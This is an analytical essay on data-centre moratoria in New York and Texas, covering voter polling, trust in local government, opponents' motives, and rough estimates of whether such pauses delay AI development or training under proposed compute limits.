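People living near a proposed data centre know what they might lose. A farmer near East Fishkill worried about his farm's aquifer, which had run dry before. Neighbours can organise around a particular site and complain to a town board whose members they may know. People who fear that humans will lose control of AI have no comparable local forum.

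Strong feelings among voters don't fully explain what the governors did. In an October Quinnipiac University poll, 2% of likely New York voters said AI data centres mattered most in their choice for governor, compared with 22% for the economy and 19% for the cost of living. Some who chose the economy or the cost of living may have been thinking of electricity bills. Even so, few people vote mainly on data centres or AI, and Hochul acted while Congress did not.

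Hochul could act alone, whereas the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act needs the votes of 60 senators and probably a new president. She could also use an existing permit system. Officials must approve a large data centre before it can open, so they can delay it by withholding approval. A company needs no comparable permission to train a more powerful model in a data centre it already has, so Congress would have to create a permit requirement before officials could delay training in the same way.

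### Trust in local government

Americans trust their state and local governments more than the federal government. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* reports that in a September 2025 poll, 65% trusted their local government to handle local problems and 59% trusted their state government to handle state problems, but only 38% trusted the federal government to handle domestic problems. The gap may have grown since then, because *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that federal trust is at a record low.

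These figures need to be compared with care because Gallup asked about trust in each level of government to handle its own problems, and local problems such as potholes are less divisive than national ones such as immigration. Trust in local government may also be weakening. Morning Consult's *How Trust in America’s Institutions Is Shifting in 2025* (2025) found that it had fallen by double digits in recent years among Democrats and city residents, although Gallup found that 79% of Democrats still trusted their local government.

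People also don't always want to put the level of government they trust most in charge. In the Annenberg survey, 52% thought the federal government rather than the states should take the lead on regulating AI.

Local moratoria in Texas suggest that legal authority matters more than trust. Texas cities can control land use through zoning, but counties mostly can't. Hood County twice rejected a moratorium after a state senator warned that the county lacked the power to pass one. Hill County passed one in May and rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million. Even if residents trusted their county officials, that would not have protected the county from the lawsuit. The city of San Marcos passed a moratorium in June.

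Support for a pause didn't depend on trust in Abbott, whose critics distrusted him and so demanded a stricter one. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, and the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, both thought his pause was too weak. Hinojosa said it "could be for one day", and Miller called it "all hat and no cattle". Hinojosa promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, and she won, though her victory doesn't prove that voters wanted a longer pause.

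Higher trust might make people more willing to accept a local halt. Existing authority seems enough to explain why officials could impose one.

### What opponents want to stop

Most of the evidence on motives points to bills, water and noise. Democrats and Republicans in Texas fought projects because they feared an unstable grid, pollution from gas generators and water shortages, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune report. Abbott's audit covered these local effects, along with subsidies and ownership, but not what the AI systems in the data centres would be able to do (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Hochul's order even exempts Empire AI, a research consortium she launched that has its own supercomputer.

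Worries about AI still explain some of the support for moratoria. In AIPI's survey, support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails on AI. In WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026), Campbell, who reports on the governor, links her moratorium to a wider shift towards scepticism about AI as public concern grew and whistleblowers spoke out.

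The difference in motives matters because developers can compensate communities for many local harms. Hochul wants them to give host communities $1 million for every megawatt, and to supply their own power or pay more for electricity. If enough opponents accept such terms, advocates of an AI pause will lose allies without any reduction in the danger they care about. In the Siena poll, 63% would still not want a data centre nearby, which suggests that many opponents would be hard to win over, although the question didn't include an offer of compensation.

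### Whether the moratoria slow AI

There is little evidence that these moratoria have slowed AI development. Several critics predict that construction will move elsewhere. The data-centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's order would push investment out of the state (*New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes the head of a climate-risk company who expects data centres to go to states with friendlier rules, and a technology advocate who warns that they could go overseas. These are opinions, some from people with an interest in ending the moratorium. If the critics are right, the order would hurt New York's economy but do little to delay AI.

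The average delay to new computing capacity depends on the share of it that a pause affects, the part of that share that can't move, and the length of the pause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Texas had a quarter of the country's planned capacity and that half of this could not move. A pause of four and a half months, roughly the time from Abbott's order to the regulators' meeting on 17 December, would then delay planned US capacity by an average of about 17 days:

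0.25 × 0.5 × 4.5 months ≈ 0.56 months

The delay to AI itself could be smaller, because companies can give their most important training runs priority on the chips they already have.

New York's 50-megawatt threshold also allows very large training runs. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a site just below the threshold could power about 35,000 of them. At 10^15 operations a second each, these chips would reach the computing limit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in just over three days.

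To enforce an AI pause through data centres, officials would have to check what the chips were being used for, in existing buildings as well as new ones. They could not tell from electricity use alone whether a company was training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

A town that rejects a data centre keeps its water even if the company builds in the next state, but someone who fears losing control of AI gains almost nothing if the same model is trained elsewhere. Companies would find it harder to move if more states acted, and at least 15 besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium by October. The federal moratorium on new data centres that Sanders proposed in March 2026 would stop companies from moving to another state, but it faces the same obstacles in Congress as his ban on superintelligence. Even if it passed, companies could build abroad, and preventing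 that would require agreements with other governments.
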